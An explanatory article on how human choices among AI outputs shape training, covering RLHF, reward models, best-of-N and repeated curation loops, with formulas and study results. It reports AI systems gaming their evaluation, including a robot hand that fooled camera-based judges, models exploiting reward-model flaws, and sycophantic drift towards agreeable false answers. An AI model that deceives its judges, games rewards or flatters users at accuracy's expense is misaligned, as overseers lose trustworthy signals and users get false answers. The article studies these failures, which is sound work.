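# Human selection in the search for AI behaviour: who picks the best samples, and what their picking does

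## What does it mean for people to choose the best samples in a search?

Human selection, in the training of artificial intelligence, means using people's choices among a system's outputs to shape what it produces later. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write many answers to one question. Developers have people compare those answers, then adjust the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. The practice suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clear explanation. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this difference among the main reasons for the practice's success.

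In this kind of search, a candidate generator, usually the model, produces answers, and a selector picks among them. The selector may be a person, a group or a program standing in for them. The picks become the material for the next round, and this repeated cycle of generating, judging, selecting and adjusting is called the search loop. Every selector applies some standard, stated or not, called the selection criterion. The developer has an intended quality in mind, such as correctness or helpfulness, while the selector picks by approval, meaning whatever the selector rates highly at the moment of judging. The two overlap a good deal, but when they differ, the loop favours answers that win approval, because only approval determines the picks.

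### The cross-entropy method

The loop has its barest form in the cross-entropy method, an optimisation algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s out of work on estimating the probability of rare events. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, set it out in these steps:

1. Draw a batch of samples from a probability distribution.
2. Score every sample.
3. Set a threshold that only a fixed top fraction of the batch reaches.
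4. Keep the samples that reach it. These are the elite samples.
5. Refit the distribution to the elite samples, so that samples like them become as probable as possible, and return to step 1.

The elite fraction is often small. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives the best 10 samples out of 100 as an example. Refitting a bell curve means setting its mean and spread to those of the elite samples, by the formulas in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020).

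In engineering, the scores usually come from a formula, such as one that rates a robot's path. The five steps don't require a formula, so a person can supply the scores instead, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Suppose a model writes ten comments on a beginner's poem, differing only in warmth, from 0.1 (curt) to 1.0 (gushing) in steps of 0.1. Their mean warmth is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.29. A judge who likes warmth keeps the best two, 0.9 and 1.0, so the refitted distribution has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A judge whose ideal is 0.45 keeps 0.4 and 0.5 from the same ten comments, which gives a refitted mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation of 0.05. The candidates, the elite fraction and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so only the judge's preference determines whether the mean warmth rises or falls.

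Either choice also narrows what the next judge will see. Once the mean warmth is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a comment of warmth 0.4 is eleven standard deviations below the mean, so in practice the generator will never produce one again, even for someone who would have preferred it.

How far one round moves the distribution depends on selection pressure, the degree to which the round favours higher-rated candidates. De Vries and colleagues reduce this pressure by drawing small random groups and keeping the winners of each. In the smallest version, the judge sees two candidates and keeps the better one. The judge who likes warmth then moves the mean of the ten comments from 0.55 to 0.73, while the standard deviation falls only to 0.22. The comment at 1.0 makes up a fifth of the picks, the comment at 0.1 is never picked, and the rest are picked in proportion to how many rivals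 they beat. The mean moves in the same direction as with the cut at the top two, but less than half as far.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A choice between two answers is also the usual form of human judgement in language-model training. People see a pair, pick the better answer, and never have to put a number on either. To turn such picks into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

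P(a judge prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being picked. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the chances unchanged. Lambert explains that the formula treats the picks as noisy readings of one underlying strength per answer. It therefore gives A the same one-point lead whether 73% of people firmly prefer A or everyone is 73% sure that A is better.

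A reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people would pick. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model and replacing its text output with a single number, the score. They then adjust the model until, across a large set of pairs, the answers people chose tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. People can read only so many answers, so the reward model scores the rest, including answers unlike any that people compared.

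### Best-of-N, fine-tuning on chosen answers, and RLHF

Best-of-N is a single round of the loop without the refit, so the model doesn't change. The developer draws N answers from the model, scores them all, and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

Fine-tuning on chosen answers also refits the model to them. In Lambert's account, a developer has the model generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each of many questions, ranks them with a reward model, and trains the model further on the top ones. The developer still has to decide what "top" means. Lambert works through an example with five questions and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each question gives one training example per question. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two examples from one question and none from another, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The rule for choosing answers can therefore also determine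 which questions the model keeps learning from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. In the warmth example, each elite comment's probability rises from 1/10 to 1/2, a ratio of 5, so the elite set's divergence from the original ten comments is log 5, about 1.61. That figure is the same for the judge who likes warmth and the judge whose ideal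 is 0.45. A developer who limits KL divergence limits how far the search moves, but the selector still decides the direction.

Best-of-N doesn't change the model, but it still has a divergence, because the answers that reach the user follow a different distribution from the model's own. The usual formula for this divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for sixteen. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) works through one case in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N rises. Published curves that rely on the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-N has moved from the model's distribution.

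These methods all multiply an answer's starting probability by a weight that never falls as the answer's score rises. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes this form for best-of-N and RLHF. The cut in the cross-entropy method has the same form.

| Method | Weight on an answer | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Equal for all elite answers, zero for the rest | The distribution is a new fit to the elite samples |
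| Best-of-N | N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's answers that score lower | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on the best of N | The best-of-N weight, as a target | Further training on the chosen answers |
| RLHF | Proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty | Many small gradient steps |

With N = 4, the best answer the model can write becomes four times as likely to reach the user, and a middling one half as likely. Unlike the hard cut, RLHF uses graded scores, so an answer that wins by a wide margin gains more than one that wins narrowly, and in principle no answer's probability drops to zero. RLHF also changes the model by gradient steps instead of refitting it completely. These steps are small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that raise the probability of better-scoring answers and can lower that of worse ones.

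Repeated picking can nonetheless produce the same distribution as RLHF. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which people pick one of K samples by the Bradley-Terry rule and the next model learns only from the picks. As K grows large, each round multiplies the probability of a sample with reward r by e^r, up to a common factor, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tr). This is the RLHF weight with penalty strength β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking match one RLHF run with β = 1/10. The equivalence requires very many samples per pick, a model flexible enough to learn any distribution and a reward that stays fixed. With few samples, the model changes more slowly. If people choose among four, no sample can become more than four times as likely in a round.

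How much a model gains from the verdicts also depends on how it learns from them. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared two methods of training a small language model on counting problems, with a program checking the answers in place of a human judge. The first method fine-tuned the model on only the correct answers. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and raises or lowers the probability of each depending on how its score compares with the group's average. On the same 73 training problems, fine-tuning reached 66.9% accuracy on fresh problems, about the same as the untrained model (67.3%), while GRPO reached 77.8%. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each on answers from the latest model, reached 70.1%. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which the fine-tuning method discards. The experiment covers one artificial task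 and one model, with three runs per method, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The program also had the correct answer to every problem. With a fallible judge, a method that learns more from each verdict should also learn more of the judge's mistakes.

De Vries and colleagues show that selecting by rank has its own bias towards risk, so candidates with variable scores do better than their average deserves. A lucky score puts such a candidate among the elite, while an unlucky one only keeps it out of a group it might have missed anyway. Human ratings vary from one reading to the next, so some answers will be among the elite only because a rater happened to score them generously.

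### Selectors and generators

People can generate the candidates in a search, select among them, or do both. In ordinary RLHF, the model generates and people select. Users of the image generator Midjourney also select when they request an image, receive four pictures and ask for a larger version of one. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, so a user who only wanted a better image has also selected training data for any model that learns from the dataset. People can also write the candidates themselves, such as example answers, and leave the selection to others or to a program.

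The generator determines which samples can be chosen. If none of the ten comments on the poem pointed out a faulty rhyme, neither judge could have chosen one that did. A developer can widen the choice by generating more samples or by drawing them from several models, but Lambert notes that extra samples help only if the scorer can tell good from bad.

### Three routes away from the intended quality

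In drift towards approval, the search moves towards what pleases the selector and away from the intended quality. This can happen in three ways.

A search with a fixed criterion can come to favour answers that exploit the criterion's errors. Say the developer wants useful comments on the poem, and the judge rewards warmth because warm comments have mostly been the useful ones. Warmth may go with usefulness up to a warmth of 0.6, but at 0.95 the comments are all praise and the beginner learns nothing, even though the judge's standard has not changed. This is called over-optimisation: a stand-in score keeps rising while the intended quality stalls or falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and strings of rare words that trigger a flaw in the reward model. Sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or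 sound judgement, can arise in the same way. Lambert traces it partly to preference data that give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy.

The judges' standard can shift. A judge whose ideal warmth was 0.45 might read comments of warmth 0.6 for a month, come to find 0.45 cold, and start keeping comments at 0.7. The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the same answer always earns the same reward. Lambert objects that human preferences drift with experience, and that judging many examples in a row can change them, even though the analysis treats every judgement as independent. The loop may contribute to the shift, since it determines what the judges read.

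The developer can also change which signals count. If the judge who likes warmth replaces the judge whose ideal is 0.45, the comments will grow warmer even though neither judge has changed their mind. In practice, the developer may instead change how much weight each signal gets, for example by adding users' behaviour to the comparisons made by paid raters. Lambert mentions behaviour such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry reply.

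More than one of these can happen at once, but a developer can help tell them apart by saving a batch of answers from the first round and showing it to the same judges later. If their ratings of those answers change by more than they usually vary, the judges' standard has shifted. If the ratings stay steady but the training score built from them and other signals changes, the developer has changed the signals. If both stay steady, and new answers score higher and higher while doing worse on separate accuracy checks, the search is exploiting errors that were in the criterion from the start.

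## How much judging can people do, and what stands in for them?

Programmers used people's choices to guide searches decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human preferences. They adapted evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on breeding. A program generates a set of candidates, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, then alters and recombines the best to produce the next generation. In interactive evolution, a person's choices replace the fitness function.

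The biologist Richard Dawkins made the first example of interactive evolution in 1986. His biomorphs were insect-like line drawings, each grown from a few "genes" that set the number and angles of its branches. Dawkins picked a drawing he liked, the program mutated its genes to make new drawings, and he picked again. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers from the field that followed, on subjects from music to car design. In one experiment, people adjusted three lights to give a computer-drawn woman a requested mood. Interactive evolution helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but it gave experienced designers no significant advantage.

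### Fatigue and noisy judgement

Fatigue usually ends an interactive search after 10 or 20 generations, according to Takagi's survey. Each generation also has to be small, because pictures must fit on one screen and a listener must remember sounds long enough to compare them. SBART, an art program in the survey, shows 20 images per generation, so a person must look at 400 images in a search of 20 generations.

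So few candidates may not include a good design, and so few rounds leave little chance to recover from a bad pick. Bad picks happen because the same person may rate the same picture differently on another occasion. Takagi nevertheless thought this noise did little harm, and pointed to simulations that used measured fluctuations in human ratings. He reasoned that results a person can't tell apart count as equally good. Someone designing the next model of a familiar car will accept any of several designs with the right look, so the search only has to find one of them. Noise should matter more to a witness reconstructing a suspect's face, who needs one particular face.

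Some designers shortened each judgement. GenJam, a program that composes jazz melodies, lets a listener press a "good" or "bad" button while the music plays. Takagi explains that the program evolves phrases instead of whole melodies, so the listener can judge without hearing a complete tune.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into scores

Many search algorithms expect a number for every candidate, while people often find it easier to say which of two they prefer. In 2020, Powers, Pell and Bongard, in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, described a go-between that converts comparisons into numbers. They call it a surrogate evaluator. It works as follows:

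1. The first candidate goes at the top of a tree and gets the value 0.
2. The program asks a person whether the second candidate is better than the first. If it is, it goes to the right with the value 1. If not, it goes to the left with the value −1.
3. Each later candidate starts at the top and moves right or left after each comparison, until it reaches an empty place.
4. A candidate at the far right gets its parent's value plus 1, and one at the far left gets its parent's value minus 1. Anywhere else, it gets the average of its parent's and grandparent's values.
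5. The search algorithm receives this value as if a formula had computed it.

A candidate that beats the first (value 0) and loses to the second (value 1) gets 0.5. The tree keeps the number of questions per candidate low without learning to predict anyone's answers. If it is well balanced, the thousandth candidate needs about ten comparisons and the five-thousandth about twelve.

Powers and colleagues tested the tree only with simulated judges. They ran 13 search algorithms on each of 24 standard mathematical functions, with 5,000 candidates per run. For each pairing of algorithm and function, the algorithm saw the function's values directly in one set of 120 runs. In eight more sets of 120, it saw only values from the tree, and a simulated judge used the hidden function to answer each comparison. The judge's accuracy varied by set, from 100% down to 50%, which is pure guessing. When the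 judge was always right, nearly all pairings did at least as well with the tree as without it, and most did better. The exception was an algorithm that estimates slopes from small random shifts, which did significantly worse on 12 of the 24 functions. When the judge was right 95% of the time, 34% of pairings did significantly worse with the tree, and only two did significantly better.

Errors add up as a candidate moves down the tree. At 95% accuracy, a candidate that needs twelve comparisons gets through all of them correctly only 54% of the time, and one error near the top puts it in the wrong half of the tree. This result looks worse than Takagi's, but Powers and colleagues scored each search on the exact value it reached, whereas Takagi had in mind searches that can stop anywhere in a broad region. Real judges may also do better than the simulated ones, which were as likely to err on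 an obvious difference as on a tiny one.

The larger obstacle is the workload. Even in a perfectly balanced tree, 5,000 candidates take about 54,000 comparisons, or 60 hours at four seconds each. The tree lets almost any search algorithm use human judgement, but a search that long needs far more judging than one person can do.

### Candidates that people can tell apart

The choice of candidates also affects how much information a search gets from each answer. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who teach a robot by ranking its movements. One existing method, CMA-ES, works much like the cross-entropy method, with a person ranking the candidates. It also stretches the bell curve that candidates are drawn from in the directions that led to the preferred ones.

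Most samples from a bell curve lie near its mean, so the person often has to rank movements that look almost the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two candidates' scores differ by 0.1, a person picks the better one only 52% of the time, so rankings of such candidates are mostly noise.

A second existing method, information gain, chooses the question whose answer should reveal the most about the person's preferences. It picks movements that look different from one another but that the program currently rates as equally good. These are easy to rank, but they don't get better, so the person keeps answering without seeing progress. Once the program's estimate is nearly right, the person would also rate these movements about equally, and they tend to be mediocre.

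Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It draws many samples from the CMA-ES bell curve, groups them into one cluster for each candidate the person will see, and shows the centre of each cluster. The bell curve shifts towards better movements, while the clustering keeps the candidates in each round distinct.

In simulation, 100 artificial users ranked four candidates in each of 30 rounds. The researchers measured alignment, which is 1 when the estimated preference points in the same direction as the true one and 0 when the two are unrelated. When four numbers described each movement, information gain did best, with an average alignment of 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 numbers, CMA-ES-IG reached 0.52, plain CMA-ES 0.46 and information gain 0.37. CMA-ES-IG showed users better candidates on average in every setting. Dennler and colleagues report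 that its accuracy was at most 0.03 below its rivals' in four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and designing a robot's voice. But in their averages for the voice task the gap is 0.05, with an alignment of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

Fourteen people also taught two real robots, an arm that handed over a marker, cup or spoon and a small tabletop robot that gestured to show happiness, sadness or anger. They ranked three movements at a time, which was meant to suit human working memory. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG's ease of use at 5.50, compared with 4.87 for plain CMA-ES. They also rated it higher for visibly adapting to their answers, and most often ranked it first of the three methods. The participants were all university students, and their ratings measure how the teaching felt. Nobody could observe their preferences directly, so we can't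 tell from the study whether the robots ended up moving more as each person wanted.

### A backflip from 900 judgements

The tree and the clustering both need a person in every round. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained a neural network to do most of the judging instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the network learned from their choices to predict a reward, which the agent then trained on. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings, and the network's predictions were used for the rest.

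One task was to make a simulated robot do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for. This took around 900 pieces of human feedback, according to DeepMind (2017). Christiano and colleagues put the time for such new behaviours at about an hour, or about four seconds per judgement. Nine hundred judgements are only about twice the 400 images in a long session with SBART. One person could still do all the judging, because the reward model turned a small set of judgements into a score for everything else the agent did.

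The same project provided an early case of a search producing behaviour that fooled its human judges. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from camera images. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The developers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

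### The cost of a stand-in

A reward model can score millions of answers, but some of its high scores are mistakes, and a search for high scores will find those too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Using human raters would have taken a very large number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

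As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple formulas fitted the curves. In the table, g and h are constants that differ between the two methods (the paper calls them α and β), log is the natural logarithm, and the starting score is zero. The last two rows follow from the formulas.

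| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d × (g − h × d) | d × (g − h × log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | g / 2h | e^(g/h − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | Twice the peak distance | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

In an invented best-of-N example with g = 1 and h = 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, returns to 0.75 at d = 3 and falls to zero at d = 4. By the usual formula for converting d to a number of answers, the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150. Someone who watched only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop there. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula for the gold score from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

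Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. The first is random noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus noise that varies as much as the true score does. If an answer scores two points above average, its true score is then, on average, only one point above average, because noise accounts for half of the lead. This noise makes the gold score rise more slowly, which lowers g, but under these assumptions it can't make the gold score fall.

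The fall, which h describes, needs a different explanation. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may have learned to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, where the pattern no longer holds. Larger reward models had smaller values of h, so their gold scores fell more slowly.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this last result may depend on their training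 settings.

They also used the formula to estimate how much fresh judgements would help. If a developer covers the same distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons at each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of h × d × log k. They did not test the prediction's assumption that g and h stay the same from stage to stage.

### What later work confirms and revises

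The 2022 experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but the rise and fall has since appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove over-optimisation. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in d, the form that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't settle the exact shape of the decline.

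Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that any N achieved.

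This peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm fitted those peaks almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

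In their mathematical analysis, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The divergence at which a developer stops should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-N, the divergence grows roughly as log N, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers.

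The analysis explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. In the proof, the reward model gives each answer exactly the score that the comparisons justify on average. Further optimisation then can't lower the expected gold score, which levels off. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that score some answers higher than the evidence supports, as in the example of ever longer answers.

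Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested their curves against human judges. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models tend to resemble one another. A small reward model may share some of the gold model's mistakes, and those shared mistakes would not show up as a loss. Over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier with human judges than the curves suggest.

### Fooling the reward model and fooling the person

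The gold model is right by definition, so these curves record only one kind of failure, where the reward model gives a high score to something the person would reject. A person can still catch this by reading the answers. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, and anyone comparing the two could have said so. Such comparisons are also the data a new reward model needs to correct the mistake.

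The robot hand fooled the people judging it, who approved what only looked like a grasp. A reward model that rewarded this behaviour was therefore predicting their approval correctly, but their approval didn't match the intended quality, an actual grasp. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch as a second source of over-optimisation and state that their set-up can't capture it. Researchers later looked for it in experiments with people who judge written answers.

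More judging helps with the first failure but can make the second worse. If the developers had collected another 900 comparisons from the same camera, the reward model would have learned more firmly that a hand in front of a ball is a success. A different person, or an AI judge, would probably have made the same mistake from the same images. The white lines helped because they gave the judges information they had lacked. A touch sensor in the hand could also have exposed the error by registering whether the hand was holding the ball.

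## What does repeated selection do to the range of answers?

A search can lose accuracy even if its judges never tire, never change their standard and do all the picking themselves. This can happen in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, where each model learns only from people's picks. Suppose, for example, that users tell a chatbot a mistaken belief and it answers in one of three ways.

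| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 70% | 1.0 |
| Warm and correct | 25% | 1.3 |
| Agreeable and false | 5% | 1.5 |

These gaps in approval are modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the agreeable false answer to the blunt correct one 62% of the time, and to the warm correct one 55% of the time.

### One round of picking

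In each round, the model produces K samples and a person picks one. The chance of picking a given sample is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all K samples, where r is a sample's approval score. With two samples, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the next model on a great many picks, and the analysis assumes that this model reproduces the distribution of those picks exactly.

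An answer's share changes according to how often it wins. Suppose answer x appears among the K samples. Its chance of winning depends on its K − 1 rivals, which come from the same model, so the analysis averages over all the rivals it might meet. The answer could have appeared in any of the K places, so its probability in the next model is its old probability multiplied by

K × the average of [ e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the rivals' total e^r) ].

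This multiplier is the reweighting factor. An answer that wins one time in K has a factor of 1 and keeps its share, while one that always wins has a factor of K. The factors in the first round of the example are as follows.

| Kind of answer | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Warm and correct | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Agreeable and false | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

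With two samples per pick, the agreeable false answer grows from 5% to 6.0% in one round. It grows to 6.6% with four samples, the number Midjourney shows its users, and to 7.4% with very many.

When K is very large, the rivals' average e^r is close to the average over all the model's answers, whichever rivals are drawn, so the factor approaches e^r(x) divided by the model's average e^r. In the example, that average starts at 3.04 and e^1.5 is 4.48, so the agreeable false answer has a factor of 4.48/3.04, or 1.47.

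### Twenty rounds

In this limit, t rounds give each answer the e^(tr) weight described earlier, which matches RLHF with β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues call the match surprising because the model in the loop only learns to imitate the picked samples and never receives a score or a rejected sample.

With very large K, the example develops like this:

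| | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 70% | 28.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Warm and correct | 25% | 46.1% | 38.2% | 8.4% |
| Agreeable and false | 5% | 25.1% | 56.5% | 91.6% |
| Average approval score | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

Approval rises throughout, while the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 75%, then to 44% and finally to 8%.

The warm correct answer gains share at first and loses it later, although its approval score never changes. An answer gains share only while its e^r is above the model's average. The warm correct answer's e^r is 3.67, well above the starting average of 3.04, when most of its rivals are blunt. After six rounds, the average has reached 3.72 because blunt answers have become scarce and agreeable false ones common. The warm correct answer's share peaks at 47% in that round and then declines.

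The early rounds could therefore mislead a developer. After two rounds, 35% of the answers are warm and correct, and 11% are agreeable and false. The most visible change is the chatbot's kinder tone, and nearly nine in ten answers are still correct. The same preference for pleasant answers causes both the early improvement and the later decline.

### Why variety disappears

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

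((K − 1)/K) × (the variance of e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest score that the starting model can reach. Selection needs differences to work on. If all answers scored the same, the variance would be zero and picking would change nothing.

For very large K, a round of selection raises the average by the variance divided by the average. The variance in the example starts at 0.28, so the first round raises the average by 0.28/3.04, or 0.09. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the gain is at least this large even when random variation affects people's judgements.

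The variance must shrink toward zero, because each round raises the average in proportion to the variance, and the average can never exceed e^(r*). If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would pass that limit after a finite number of rounds.

But the variance can rise before it falls. In the example, it rises from 0.28 to 0.42 after five rounds, as the agreeable false answers go from rare to common. It then falls to 0.25 after ten rounds and 0.05 after twenty. A developer who measured the variance after five rounds might conclude that the loop was widening the range of answers.

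In the end, only the answers with the highest score remain, in their original proportions relative to each other. If the agreeable false answers came in two wordings with equal scores and starting shares of 3% and 2%, the wordings would end at 60% and 40%. The loop therefore preserves variety only where the judges have no preference, because even a slight preference eventually eliminates the lower-scoring answers.

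Zhao and colleagues show that this makes the final distribution unstable. If one of the two wordings scored 0.01 higher, it would eventually replace the other completely, though 100 rounds would change the ratio between them only by a factor of 2.7. A tiny error in how people score answers can therefore determine which answer survives. Mixing data from outside the loop (reference data) into each round can remove this instability.

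### Ten kinds of picture

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of its photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, the selection step kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. A classifier, a program that assigns pictures to classes, took the place of the people choosing. It classified 92% of test photographs correctly.

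In one experiment, the score was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "plane". A clear picture of a plane therefore had about 148 times the weight of a clear picture of something else. Over ten rounds, the average score rose steadily and the generator collapsed to producing planes. This confirms that a real neural network can follow the mathematics, although the outcome was almost certain because the score rewarded planes.

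Another experiment is more informative because its score rewarded pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever their class. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, since the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar results. A selector who only wants clear pictures can therefore end up with fewer pictures of whatever is harder to recognise.

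Individual pictures did not necessarily get worse. Precision, which roughly measures how many generated pictures could pass for real ones, rose in these experiments. A common overall measure of quality got much worse, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. Someone inspecting the pictures one at a time could therefore miss the damage, which is visible only in the collection as a whole.

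### When the judges have different tastes

Repeated selection can reduce variety even when people's tastes differ. Zhao and colleagues gave every candidate's score its own random variation, to represent raters who are inconsistent and raters who differ from one another. The loop still converged on answers with a single level of approval, the highest average value of e^r, where r is the score with its variation included.

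Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. In their loop, each pick follows one of two criteria, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. They prove that answers favoured by either criterion can survive indefinitely if the two criteria favour sufficiently different answers and the loop doesn't reinforce answers outside the two favoured groups.

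The results differ because the variation enters at different points. Zhao and colleagues draw it separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored every sample in the pick. With many samples the variation averages out, which leaves one fixed weight per answer. Falahati and colleagues apply one criterion to the whole pick. When that criterion favours a rare answer, the answer does very well because few other samples are equally good. As the answer becomes more common, it increasingly competes with samples like itself, and its advantage shrinks.

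Suppose 60% of judges give formal answers a score of 2 and casual answers 0, while the other 40% do the reverse. If each answer is weighted by the average of e^score across judges, formal answers get a weight of 4.8 and casual ones 3.6, so formal answers take over completely after enough rounds of selection. If each judge instead picks an answer from many samples, the shares settle at 63% formal and 37% casual.

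Whole picks are closer to how a person compares several answers. But if a developer fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, each answer again has a single score, and selecting on that score leads to collapse again.

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several criteria, each favouring a different class. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all pictures belong to one class and about 2.3 when the ten classes are equally common. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

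| Criteria used for the picks | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Two, in a 30:70 ratio | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Two, in a 40:60 ratio | 0.791 | 2.2 |
| Two, equally often | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Five, equally often | 1.687 | 5.4 |

The 30:70 result is much worse than the theory predicts. When the criteria are clearly separate, the shares should be close to 30% and 70%, for an entropy of about 0.61, but one class almost disappeared even though its criterion decided nearly a third of the picks.

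The theory assumes very many samples per pick and perfect retraining, and either assumption may have failed. With few samples, a rare answer is often missing from the set its supporters choose from. Suppose they always pick it when they see it, and nobody else ever does. It then grows from a tiny share only if its supporters' fraction of the picks, multiplied by the number of samples per pick (K), is greater than one. Support of 30% is therefore enough with four samples per pick but not with three.

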